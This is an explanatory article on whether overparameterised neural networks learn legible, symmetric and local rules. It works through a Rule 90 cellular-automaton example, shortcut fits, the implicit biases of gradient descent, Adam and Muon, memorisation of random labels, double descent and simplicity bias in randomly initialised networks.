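# Do overparameterised neural networks learn human-legible rules? Symmetry, locality and generalisation

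## What does it mean for a network to have spare capacity, and to have learned a rule?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit their examples or to express the rule behind them. Such a network can fit the same examples in many ways. Some fits amount to the short rule a person would write down. Others depend on irrelevant parts of the input, treat equivalent inputs differently, or split the task into many special cases. Machine-learning theorists study which of these fits training tends to produce, and interpretability researchers, who examine the internals of trained networks, study how to tell the fits apart.

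### Fitting the data and the freedom left over

A network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The results are the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. The layers between the input and the last layer are called hidden layers.

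Training uses a measure of error called the loss, such as the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, it calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Many training procedures add weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights that also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The loss is calculated only on the training examples, so researchers hold back some test examples and measure the error on them after training to estimate how the network will do on other examples.

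Polynomials, like neural networks, can have freedom left over after fitting, as Pareschi (2026) finds in *From Horner's rule to neural networks*. With fewer coefficients than data points, an exact fit is generally impossible. With equal numbers, there is normally exactly one. With more coefficients than points, there are many, and the fitting procedure selects among them. The smallest case is a line y = a + bx and one data point, (1, 1). The line passes through the point whenever a + b = 1. At x = 3, however, the line with (a, b) = (1, 0) gives 1, the line with (0, 1) gives 3, and the line with (½, ½), which has the smallest a² + b², gives 2.

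The same comparison of unknowns with equations gives a working definition of overparameterisation for networks. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) calls a network with D parameters overparameterised when D is larger than qN, where N is the number of training examples and each example has q output numbers. Infinitely many parameter settings may then fit every example, and any setting that does is called an interpolating solution.

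These solutions can behave quite differently away from the data. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) describes an experiment with ten small networks trained from different random starting weights on the same noiseless data. All ten matched the data in the training region but disagreed with one another outside it, and widening the region did not fix this. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) uses D'Amour and colleagues' term "underspecified" for this kind of training pipeline, which can produce many distinct predictors that have the same validation results but behave differently in use.

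### A strip of cells

A strip of twelve cells has its two ends joined, so every cell has two neighbours. Each cell is either on (1) or off (0). At each time step, a cell turns on if exactly one of its neighbours is on, and otherwise turns off. The new value of cell 4 is therefore cell 3 XOR cell 5, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ. This update rule is called Rule 90, and the strip is a one-dimensional cellular automaton, an array of cells that all update by the same fixed rule. The Game of Life is a two-dimensional cellular automaton.

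The rule is local because each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input, so cell 9 cannot affect the next value of cell 4. It is also symmetric, since shifting the whole pattern one place shifts the result by the same amount, and reflecting the strip reflects the result. This property is called equivariance. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (Lewis, Ghani and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the condition that transforming the input and then applying the function gives the same result as applying the function and then transforming the output. A function also counts as symmetric if its output stays the same when the input is shifted or reflected, as with the number of cells that are on after the tick. The rule is legible because a person can state it in a sentence, check it and apply it by hand.

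Suppose that every training strip consists of a six-cell pattern written twice, such as 110100 110100. There are 64 such strips among the 4,096 possible ones, and in each of them cell 9 matches cell 3. A network could therefore compute cell 4 as cell 9 XOR cell 5, follow the true rule for every other cell, and make no error on any training strip. Yet its function would be non-local, because cell 9 is five places from cell 4, and non-symmetric, because it treats cell 4 differently from every other cell. If cell 9 in the example is flipped, the strip becomes 110100 111100. Cells 3 and 5 are still both off, so cell 4 should turn off, but the shortcut turns it on.

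On strips drawn at random, cell 9 differs from cell 3 half the time, and whenever it does, the prediction for cell 4 is wrong. Ordinary testing could easily miss this error. If the researcher trains on fifty of the doubled strips and tests on the other fourteen, the test inputs are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data, and the shortcut scores perfectly. The error shows up on out-of-distribution strips, which are drawn in some other way. Even then, the average accuracy over all cells is about 96 per cent, because the other eleven are always right.

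There is a lot of room for such rivals. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units, connected to all twelve inputs and all twelve outputs, has 2,512 parameters, while the 64 training strips supply only 768 output values to match. The rule needs only nine parameters if the network reuses them at every cell. Two hidden units are enough, because the XOR is the sum of ReLU(left − right) and ReLU(right − left). The training strips don't constrain the outputs for the other 4,032 strips, so for cell 4 alone, 2^4032 functions agree with all the data.

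Assumptions quickly reduce that number. Suppose the learner can only represent functions in which each cell depends on its two neighbours, in the same way at every position. There are sixteen such functions, one for each way of assigning on or off to the four combinations of neighbours. The doubled strips contain all four combinations, so they rule out all but one function. Lewis and colleagues prove a similar result for functions on lists. Reversing a list commutes with changing the values of its elements and with deleting elements by value. Given those two symmetries, the single example that [2, 3] becomes [3, 2] determines how to reverse a list of any length.

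A learner's inductive bias is everything that makes it generalise one way rather than another, including its architecture, starting weights and training procedure. Implicit bias is the part that comes from the training procedure, which favours some interpolating solutions over others even when they all have the same loss.

More examples do not always remove the need for such a preference. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke to language models. Kripke's invented operation "quus" agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so the answers of someone who has only ever added smaller numbers fit both operations. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, prove that a similar problem arises for learners whose answers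 depend on a quantity that keeps growing with the input, such as a position or a count. For any training size, there is another learner that acts identically in every situation the training inputs produce but answers differently on some longer input. Their solution, like the sixteen rules above, limits what an answer may depend on. If a learner has finitely many internal states and its answers depend only on whether things match, then being right on all inputs up to some finite size guarantees being right on every input its memory can hold.

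### Outputs, mechanism and description

The claim that a network "has learned the rule" may be about its outputs, its mechanism, or a description someone can give of it. The claim can be true of a network in one of these senses and false in another.

Judged by its outputs alone, a network has learned the rule if it gives the right answer on every possible input, which for the strip means all 4,096 and not just the doubled ones. A function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs, so a network that is right on every strip computes a function exactly as symmetric and as local as the rule, however irregular its weights look. If flipping cell 9 ever changed the network's answer for cell 4, one of the two answers would be wrong.

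"Non-local" and "non-symmetric" can therefore describe two different faults. The shortcut through cell 9 is a fault in the function away from the training data, and the right test strip reveals it. A fault can also lie in the mechanism, the steps by which the weights turn an input into an output. For example, a correct network could have two extra hidden units that both copy cell 9, and its output for cell 4 could add three times one copy and subtract three times the other. The two contributions cancel on every strip, so the function stays local while part of the mechanism depends on a distant cell. A lookup table with 4,096 stored answers is a more extreme case, because it has the right function but contains no step that compares two neighbours.

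A mechanism follows the rule when its steps correspond to the rule's steps. For each cell, such a mechanism picks out the two neighbours and compares them, and the result determines the output. Philosophers make a similar distinction for people. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, points out that any action conforms to infinitely many rules, and that conforming to a rule is of little interest by itself.

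Experiments confirm that correct outputs do not reveal how a network computes them. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained thirty recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, a task that amounts to applying XOR repeatedly. All thirty reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activity of a set of hidden units with activity from a run on a different sequence, and checked whether the output switched to the answer for that other sequence. In each network, they looked for the smallest set that made this switch more than 90 per cent of the time. It had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

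The size of a set is a coarse measure. It shows that the networks differ inside, but not that a two-unit network is closer to the rule than a four-unit one. He and colleagues found even more variation among ten training runs of one small language model, where between one and five internal components carried the answer to a grammatical task. Those runs were only 91 to 99 per cent accurate, however, so they may also have computed different functions. The team built two small networks with identical input–output behaviour. No number of input–output trials could distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit did so with odds of 20 to 1 after about seventeen trials.

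Finding a usable description is a separate step, because a network's mechanism may follow the rule without anyone having worked out from the weights that it does. A description can also be short and accurate when the network has learned the wrong rule. For example, "cell 4 turns on when exactly one of cells 5 and 9 is on" is as easy to state and apply as the true rule, so legibility is not evidence that the learned rule is correct.

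Barman and colleagues draw a related distinction when testing language models. They used 214 arithmetic word problems, each paired with a variant that had the same structure but different numbers. They asked a model to write down the general function behind each problem and apply it to the variant, and tested separately whether the model could solve the problem directly. A language model can at least attempt to state the function itself, whereas a person has to do this for a network that only turns strips into strips.

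### Symmetry of the task, the mechanism and the parameters

The word "symmetry" has three uses in this literature that are easy to confuse. The symmetry of a task is a property of the rule, meaning that shifting or reflecting the strip changes the correct answer in a corresponding way. Any network that computes the correct function has the same symmetry.

A network's mechanism is symmetric if it handles equivalent inputs by equivalent internal steps. Two ReLU units can compute XOR in more than one way. One is ReLU(left − right) + ReLU(right − left), and another is ReLU(left + right) − 2 ReLU(left + right − 1). Both give the right answer for all four combinations of on and off. A network that used one method at cell 4 and the other at cell 5 would compute a shift-symmetric function by a mechanism that varies from cell to cell.

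The two methods also show why "every possible input" needs a stated range. If both neighbours are set to 0.5, a value that no cell ever takes, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 1. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) found the same split in trained networks. Starting from random weights, gradient descent arrived at six distinct two-unit ReLU networks for XOR, which fall into two families that agree on the task but compute different functions between the on/off values.

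A network's weights also have symmetries, which are separate from those of the task. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) define a parameter-space symmetry as a transformation of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged. In the strictest form, the network's output stays the same for every input. One example is reordering the hidden units along with their connections. Another, for ReLU units, is multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. The 100-unit network above has about 9 × 10^157 orderings of its hidden layer, all with the same function, and the network that takes the shortcut through cell 9 has exactly as many. These symmetries come from the architecture, so they are not evidence that training has found the symmetry of the task.

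Theiss and colleagues prove that these transformations, which leave the network's function unchanged, alter a layer's activity by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, and that wider networks allow more of this variation, up to a ceiling. Two wide networks with identical functions can therefore show nearly uncorrelated patterns of internal activity. A preference for small weights can remove this variation. Among the settings that these transformations connect, and under conditions that all six XOR networks meet, those with the smallest sum of squared weights share a single pattern of internal similarities between inputs. Features that contribute nothing to the output are absent from this pattern. The theorem does not establish that gradient descent, with or without weight decay, reaches these smallest-weight settings.

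## Which of the solutions that fit the data does gradient descent pick?

For a linear model trained on squared error, gradient descent picks the fitting solution nearest to its starting weights. If it starts from zero, that is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. The loss has no term that penalises large weights, but a short proof shows why gradient descent still finds this solution.

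### The nearest solution

Suppose a model has more weights than training examples and predicts w·x, the sum of each input times its weight. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

1. The gradient of this loss is a sum over the examples, in which each example contributes its input vector multiplied by its error. Every update is therefore a combination of the training inputs, and weights that start at zero always remain such a combination.
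2. If the steps are small enough and an exact fit exists, the errors shrink to zero, so the final weights w fit every example.
3. Let w′ be any other solution that fits. Both solutions give the same prediction on each training input, so the difference w′ − w is at right angles to all of those inputs. It is then also at right angles to w, which is a combination of them.
4. By Pythagoras, |w′|² = |w|² + |w′ − w|², so w′ is longer than w.

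A linear model with two weights fits the single data point x = (1, 2), y = 2 whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. Gradient descent from zero with a step size of 0.1 halves the error at each step. The weights move in the direction of x, through (0.2, 0.4), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.35, 0.7), and converge to (0.4, 0.8). This solution uses both components of x, while the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, (0, 1), uses only the second. On the new input (3, 2), the first solution predicts 2.8 and the second predicts 2, and we can't tell from the one data point which is right.

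Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, give the result for any starting point. They analyse gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and show that training never changes the part of the starting weights at right angles to the training inputs. For instance, training from (1, 0) ends at (1.2, 0.4), which predicts 4.4 on the new input. If the starting weights are random, the unchanged part is random too, which is one way that networks trained on the same data can disagree on other inputs.

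### Changing the parameters changes the answer

Now we write each weight as a difference of squares, w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂², and let gradient descent adjust the u's and v's. The model can still represent every linear function of its two inputs. If u₁, v₁, u₂ and v₂ all start at α, both weights still start at zero.

But the training path is different. By the chain rule, u₂ changes at a rate proportional to its size, so it grows like money at compound interest. Because the second input is twice as large as the first, the proportional growth rate of u₂ is twice that of u₁. Solving the equations for very small steps gives w₁ = 2α² sinh(q) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(2q), where q rises from zero until the model fits. For small α, w₁ is roughly α√w₂, so it approaches zero as α shrinks.

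| Starting value α | Final weights | Prediction on (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 2.79 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 2.19 |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 2.02 |

Gradient descent ends close to the spread-out solution (0.4, 0.8) from a large initialisation and close to the sparse solution (0, 1) from a small one. The data, the loss and the set of available functions are the same in both cases.

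Chou and colleagues state a theorem for weights written as products of L factors that all start at α. For non-negative weights, gradient flow reaches a sum that exceeds the smallest possible sum by at most a fraction that vanishes as α goes to zero. This bound is much tighter with more factors. For two weights, a smallest possible sum of 1 and α = 0.01, it allows an excess of 8 per cent with two factors and 0.4 per cent with three. A similar result holds for weights written as differences of products, which can also be negative. If the true weights are sparse and the inputs meet a technical condition, gradient flow approximately recovers them from fewer examples than there are weights.

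Training is slow when the initial weights are small, because the origin is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

### Lazy and rich training

The table also shows two regimes of training. At α = 1, none of the four underlying numbers changes by more than 22 per cent. At α = 0.01, one of them grows about a hundredfold. Theorists call training lazy when a network's internal features barely change from their random initial state, and rich when the features change substantially to fit the data.

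In lazy training, a network behaves almost like its linear approximation around the starting parameters. Its output is roughly the starting output plus the sum of each parameter's change multiplied by the output's starting sensitivity to that parameter. These sensitivities are the fixed features of a linear model, so the proof above applies, and gradient descent finds the fit that needs the smallest change in the parameters. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two inputs are in terms of these features.

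Larger starting weights push a network towards the lazy regime, and greater width can too. Suppose a hidden layer has m units and the network divides the sum of their contributions by √m. Each weight then needs to move by only about 1/√m to change the output by a fixed amount, so the changes are negligible in a very wide layer. If the network divides by m instead, each weight must move substantially however wide the layer is. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced laziness to this choice of scale rather than to width alone.

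Lazy training is much easier to analyse, but Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a theorem about it may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how it learns features. A network that barely changes its random hidden units can fit the data by combining them, but it cannot build a new unit that compares two neighbouring cells.

Rich training is not always better, because the best preference depends on the true weights. If the true weights in the two-weight example are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the average of all the true weights consistent with the data is (0.4, 0.8). If most true weights are zero, (0, 1) is a better guess. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, study this dependence through mirror descent, a family of algorithms that generalises gradient descent. For linear models with a suitable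 starting point, each member finds the fit that minimises a chosen convex function of the weights. They calculate the lowest error that any choice of function can achieve on very large problems with bell-curve inputs, and show that this error depends on the whole distribution of the true weights.

An earlier experiment compared versions of mirror descent on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 11 million weights. The version that favours sparse weights, which are often easier to describe, generalised worse than ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. The best version penalised the tenth powers of the weights, which favours many moderate weights over a few large ones.

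### Margins

Classification needs a separate analysis because its usual loss has no minimum at finite weights. Suppose a linear model labels each input by the sign of w·x, and some w gets every label right. The logistic loss for an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is w·x multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. This loss shrinks as m grows but never reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the length of w forever, but the predicted labels depend only on its direction.

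Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest m over the training examples as large as possible for weights of a fixed length. Their theorem requires separable data, a smooth loss with an exponential tail and a small enough step size. Unlike the result for squared error, it holds from any starting point.

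The loss's exponential tail explains why gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction. When the weights are large, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest margins contribute far more than the rest. Further updates are therefore almost entirely combinations of those examples. The maximum-margin direction is also a combination of the smallest-margin examples.

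Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance from that direction has fallen only as 1/log t. Halving the distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The solution can therefore keep changing long after it classifies every training example correctly and the loss is tiny.

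### Low rank

Many networks multiply one weight matrix by another, and this product structure has its own bias. Every matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value, and the matrix's rank is the number of patterns with non-zero strength. In a rank-one matrix, all the rows are multiples of a single row. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so minimising it tends to favour low rank, just as minimising the sum of absolute weights tends to favour sparsity.

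Suppose a two-by-two table has 1 in the top left corner, 2 in the top right and bottom left, and an unknown entry in the bottom right. If the table must also be the product of a matrix with its own transpose, the unknown entry must be at least 4. Of the allowed values, 4 gives the smallest nuclear norm. It also gives the table rank one, because the second row is then twice the first.

Chou and colleagues report a theorem that gradient flow on a product of matrices reaches the smallest nuclear norm among solutions with no negative eigenvalues. The theorem applies in the limit as the initial values shrink to zero, assumes that training converges to a fit, and requires the measurement matrices to commute, meaning that the order in which they are multiplied doesn't matter. This last condition is so restrictive that even the two-by-two table violates it. In experiments without the condition, they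 tried to recover 20-by-20 matrices of rank two, which have 76 degrees of freedom. Products of three and four matrices succeeded with close to the smallest possible number of measurements, while products of two needed considerably more, a result that existing theory cannot yet fully explain.

The solution gradient descent picks depends partly on the order in which it learns. Starting from small weights, it learns the strongest pattern first and weaker ones later, so the rank of the product of the weight matrices rises in stages. Stopping early leaves a low-rank approximation.

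### Two kinds of frequency

Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, found that gradient descent prefers a different kind of solution from the local ones one might expect. They studied networks without nonlinear functions, trained on separable data, with filters that were as wide as the whole input and wrapped around its ends. They also assumed that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions.

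The whole network computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, and its weights can be written as a sum of waves around the ring. Among solutions with a given margin, gradient descent on a two-layer network finds one that minimises the sum of the wave sizes, which favours patterns made from few frequencies. More layers strengthen this preference, but the theorem then guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the overall minimum. A fully connected linear network reaches the ordinary maximum-margin solution at any depth.

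On the ring of twelve cells, this bias works against locality. A predictor that uses only one cell needs all twelve frequencies, while one that uses every cell equally needs only one. If both have weight vectors of length 1, their wave sizes add up to 3.46 and 1 respectively, so other things being equal, the bias favours the predictor that uses every cell. Practical convolutional networks are local because their designers give them short filters.

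Frequency can also describe how quickly a network's output varies as its input changes. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman and colleagues (2019) trained deep ReLU networks to reproduce a sum of sine waves. The networks learned the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes.

In lazy training, the error splits into independent patterns, and each one shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the neural tangent kernel. Slowly varying patterns usually shrink fastest. If one pattern shrinks a hundred times as fast as another, then when 1 per cent of the faster one is left, 95 per cent of the slower one remains. With enough time, the network also fits the rapidly varying patterns at the training points, but the solution that changes the weights least tends to be smooth between those points. This helps when the true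 rule is smooth, but helps less with a rule such as parity, where changing any single input reverses the answer.

### What the optimiser changes

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. In the two-weight example, the gradient for the second weight is always twice that for the first. The division cancels this difference, so Adam moves both weights equally if we ignore the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. If it starts from zero and converges, it ends at (⅔, ⅔), the fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. This solution predicts 3.33 on the input (3, 2), while the gradient descent solution predicts 2.8.

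*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends this kind of result to some nonlinear networks. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The paper shows that, with a decaying step size, Adam without its stabilising constant is biased towards a large margin relative to the largest weight. For momentum gradient descent, the margin is relative to the ordinary length of the weight vector. The theorems concern points that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, and such points may not have the largest margin overall. The theorems also require the network to be smooth, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. Researchers have also used margin maximisation to predict the solutions that networks find for modular addition.

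Muon is a newer optimiser that developers have used for large language models. It treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and makes its non-zero singular values approximately equal, so strong and weak patterns get steps of about the same size. In its ideal form, Muon maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of a weight matrix. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with one training input, a two-by-two matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Gradient descent picks weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while the spectral-norm solution has equal weights.

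Wu and colleagues also prove that Muon, as implemented in practice, can lose this spectral bias. The implementation divides the gradient by its size plus a small constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, then applies a fixed number of polynomial steps to make the singular values roughly equal. As a linear classifier fits its data better, the gradient shrinks until it is much smaller than the constant. Muon then only multiplies the gradient by a fixed number, as ordinary gradient descent does, so the weights converge to the ordinary maximum-margin direction. Letting the number of polynomial steps grow logarithmically during training can restore the spectral bias.

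This result concerns the very end of training, and some of its conditions are far from practice. For logistic loss, with the default constant and inputs of length 1, the theorem requires a step size below about one billionth, though the version for exponential loss has no such requirement.

Differences earlier in training may matter more. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analysed a simplified version of Muon on linear networks and found that it learns all the patterns at the same speed, whereas gradient descent learns them one at a time. The paper then tested whether learning patterns one at a time helps a network find structure that several tasks share.

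In one experiment, small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When researchers tested them on steps of −2, those trained with SGD did nearly as well as on the training step of 2, but those trained with Muon did poorly. In another experiment, a linear network had seven input formats and seven output formats for the same four-item task, and saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. It learned those 14 equally well with SGD and simplified Muon, but gave the right answers for the other 35 only with SGD.

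Learning in stages can also do harm, because the strongest pattern in the data is not always the right one. The same team added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position gave away the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer than Muon did and reached higher accuracy on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better, because the pixel was then the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. All these tests used small models, and the researchers note that instabilities have so far prevented anyone from training very large ones with SGD.

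Gradient descent, Adam and Muon all fail to solve the problem of the doubled strips, in which cell 9 always matches cell 3. If a network's first layer connects to every cell, a hidden unit's weights from cells 3 and 9 have the same gradient. All three optimisers therefore change the two weights by equal amounts, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay. If that difference is small, the trained network depends about equally on cell 3, the neighbour, and cell 9, its distant copy. When only one of them is on, the hidden units get about half the signal from the pair that they get when both are on, a value that never occurred in training. A preference for small, sparse or low-rank weights contains no information about which cells are close together, so that information has to come from the architecture or from more varied data.

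### Preferences that no norm describes

Implicit bias does not always amount to minimising some measure of size among the solutions that fit the data. Razin and Cohen (2020) constructed a counterexample in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*. A two-by-two matrix must have 1 in the top right and bottom left corners and 0 in the bottom right, while the top left entry, a, is free. Setting a = 0 gives a small solution that fits.

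When gradient flow trains a product of matrices, starting from a small multiple of the identity matrix, the determinant of the product starts positive and cannot change sign. If the top left entry is a and the bottom right entry is b, the determinant is ab minus the product of the other two entries. That product approaches 1 and b goes to zero, so a must grow without limit to keep the determinant positive. Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, although small exact solutions exist, and the matrix gets closer to rank one. In this case, gradient flow's preference can be described as one for low rank, but not as one for a small value of any norm.

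Chou and colleagues likewise do not expect a simple minimisation principle to cover every deep nonlinear network. Most exact results concern linear or shallow networks. The training procedure is only one source of preference among solutions, since networks with random weights already compute simple functions more often than complicated ones.

### Estimating the preference from a trained network

When researchers cannot prove which solutions gradient descent favours, they can try to measure its bias. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for an explicit penalty that would account for the final weights. If those weights minimise the sum of the loss and a penalty, their gradients must cancel at that point. The researchers choose a family of possible penalties and find the one whose gradient comes closest to cancelling the gradient of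 the loss.

In the two-weight example, after one step from zero, the weights are (0.2, 0.4) and the gradient of the loss is (−1, −2). The penalty ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) has gradient (0.2λ, 0.4λ), which cancels the loss gradient when λ = 5. The required λ falls to 1.67 after two steps and 0.71 after three. Stopping early thus has the same effect as penalising squared weights, with a weaker penalty the longer training runs.

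Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on penalties that were already known. They trained ReLU networks with penalties on the absolute and squared weights, and recovered their strengths accurately when the penalties were moderate. Very weak penalties had too little effect to measure accurately, and very strong ones pushed so many weights close to zero that the method could not distinguish the two types. The researchers combined training runs on different datasets to recover the full penalty that theory predicts for early stopping in linear regression with ten weights. They also used the method to estimate a known effect of step size, where larger steps act like a penalty on steep gradients.

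They then studied dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. Theorists have linked it to a penalty on squared weights. The team trained 480 networks of different widths, depths and dropout rates to classify handwritten digits. A single squared-weight penalty accounted for only a small part of the remaining gradient. They retrained ten of the networks from the same initial weights, replacing dropout with the estimated penalty. All of these networks classified every training example correctly, but only dropout improved median test accuracy, which was 98.35 per cent with dropout, 97.85 per cent with the penalty and 97.86 per cent with neither.

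The method can detect only effects that pull the weights away from where the loss gradient alone would take them. At an exact fit, the loss gradient is zero, so the best-matching penalty is zero too. In the two-weight example, the method would give a penalty of zero at both the spread-out solution (0.4, 0.8) and the sparse one (0, 1), so it could not distinguish them.

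## Why does a network that could memorise its data learn a rule at all?

Gradient descent's bias towards some solutions does not prevent a network from memorising. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random class, so that networks could fit the labels only by memorising them. Standard networks, trained with unchanged settings, fitted these random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also fitted the training images and classified many new ones correctly.

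| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images of random noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

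These results are a problem for the classical explanation of generalisation, which relies on the learner having few functions to choose from. Any one function has a 1 in 2^100 chance of matching 100 random yes-or-no labels, so if a learner can choose among only a million functions and one fits, luck is a very unlikely explanation. But if a learner can fit any labels, a perfect fit is no evidence that it has found a rule. Zhao concludes that bounds based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, and that useful ones must also account for factors such as margins, norms or the structure of the data.

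Explicit penalties do not explain this either. The networks in the table were trained without weight decay or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). With both, Inception's test accuracy rose only to 89.05 per cent. The architecture made a much bigger difference. The fully connected network has slightly more parameters than Inception and fits the true labels equally well, but its test accuracy is 33 percentage points lower.

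### Fitting noise without much harm

A perfect fit to noisy data need not ruin predictions. Suppose we fit a linear model with p independent, normally distributed inputs to 100 training labels that are pure noise with variance 1. We use least squares and, if several solutions fit exactly, choose the one with the smallest weights. On average, fitting the noise adds p/(99 − p) to the squared test error when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101.

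| Inputs | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added test error | 1.02 | 10 | 11.1 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

The error peaks near 100 inputs, where there is only one exact fit and it usually needs huge weights. With 1,000 inputs there are many exact fits, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over all of them. In many models, test error first falls as the model grows, then rises towards the point where the model can just fit the data, and then falls again. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) review reports of this pattern, called double descent, in neural networks and decision trees.

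The spreading also dilutes a real rule. If all 1,000 inputs are equally strong, the smallest solution keeps, on average, only a tenth of the squared length of the true weights. Overfitting is benign, meaning it does little harm, only if the rule lies along a few strong patterns in the inputs while the noise spreads over many weak ones. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, whose work Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, describe the fitted function as a simple part that makes the predictions plus a "spiky" part that makes the function match the training labels without much effect elsewhere.

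This explains how a network can memorise its data and still predict well, but not why the simple part should match the rule. Some theorists credit the biases of gradient descent, such as those towards small weights and large margins. Others credit the architecture, because randomly chosen parameters already tend to produce simple functions.

### Networks with random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested the second explanation without training any networks. They used a network with seven on/off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one on/off output, which can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions from those inputs to that output. They sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

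The distribution was extremely uneven. The most common function made up about 1 per cent of the sample. If all functions were equally likely, its probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The rth most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r). Extending this fitted curve to every function gives probabilities spanning 39 orders of magnitude, although the sample covered only the top of that range. The common functions all had outputs that a standard compression method could describe briefly. When the network was trained on different targets, its generalisation error rose with the target's complexity.

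A short calculation shows why this helps with learning. Suppose that a fraction p of all parameter settings computes the true rule. A function that is wrong on more than 10 per cent of inputs has less than a 0.9^m chance of matching m random training examples. Among the settings that fit all the examples, the expected share with errors above 10 per cent is therefore at most 0.9^m/p. If p is one in a million and m is 200, this bound is less than one in a thousand. The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar argument, in which the uneven probabilities replace the small set of functions that the classical theory relies on.

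*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a bound of this kind for deep networks with random weights that fit data from a narrower "teacher" network. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) tests a related bound on deep linear networks. Its results, from 1,000 random settings whose training loss happened to be below 0.01, are consistent with the bound.

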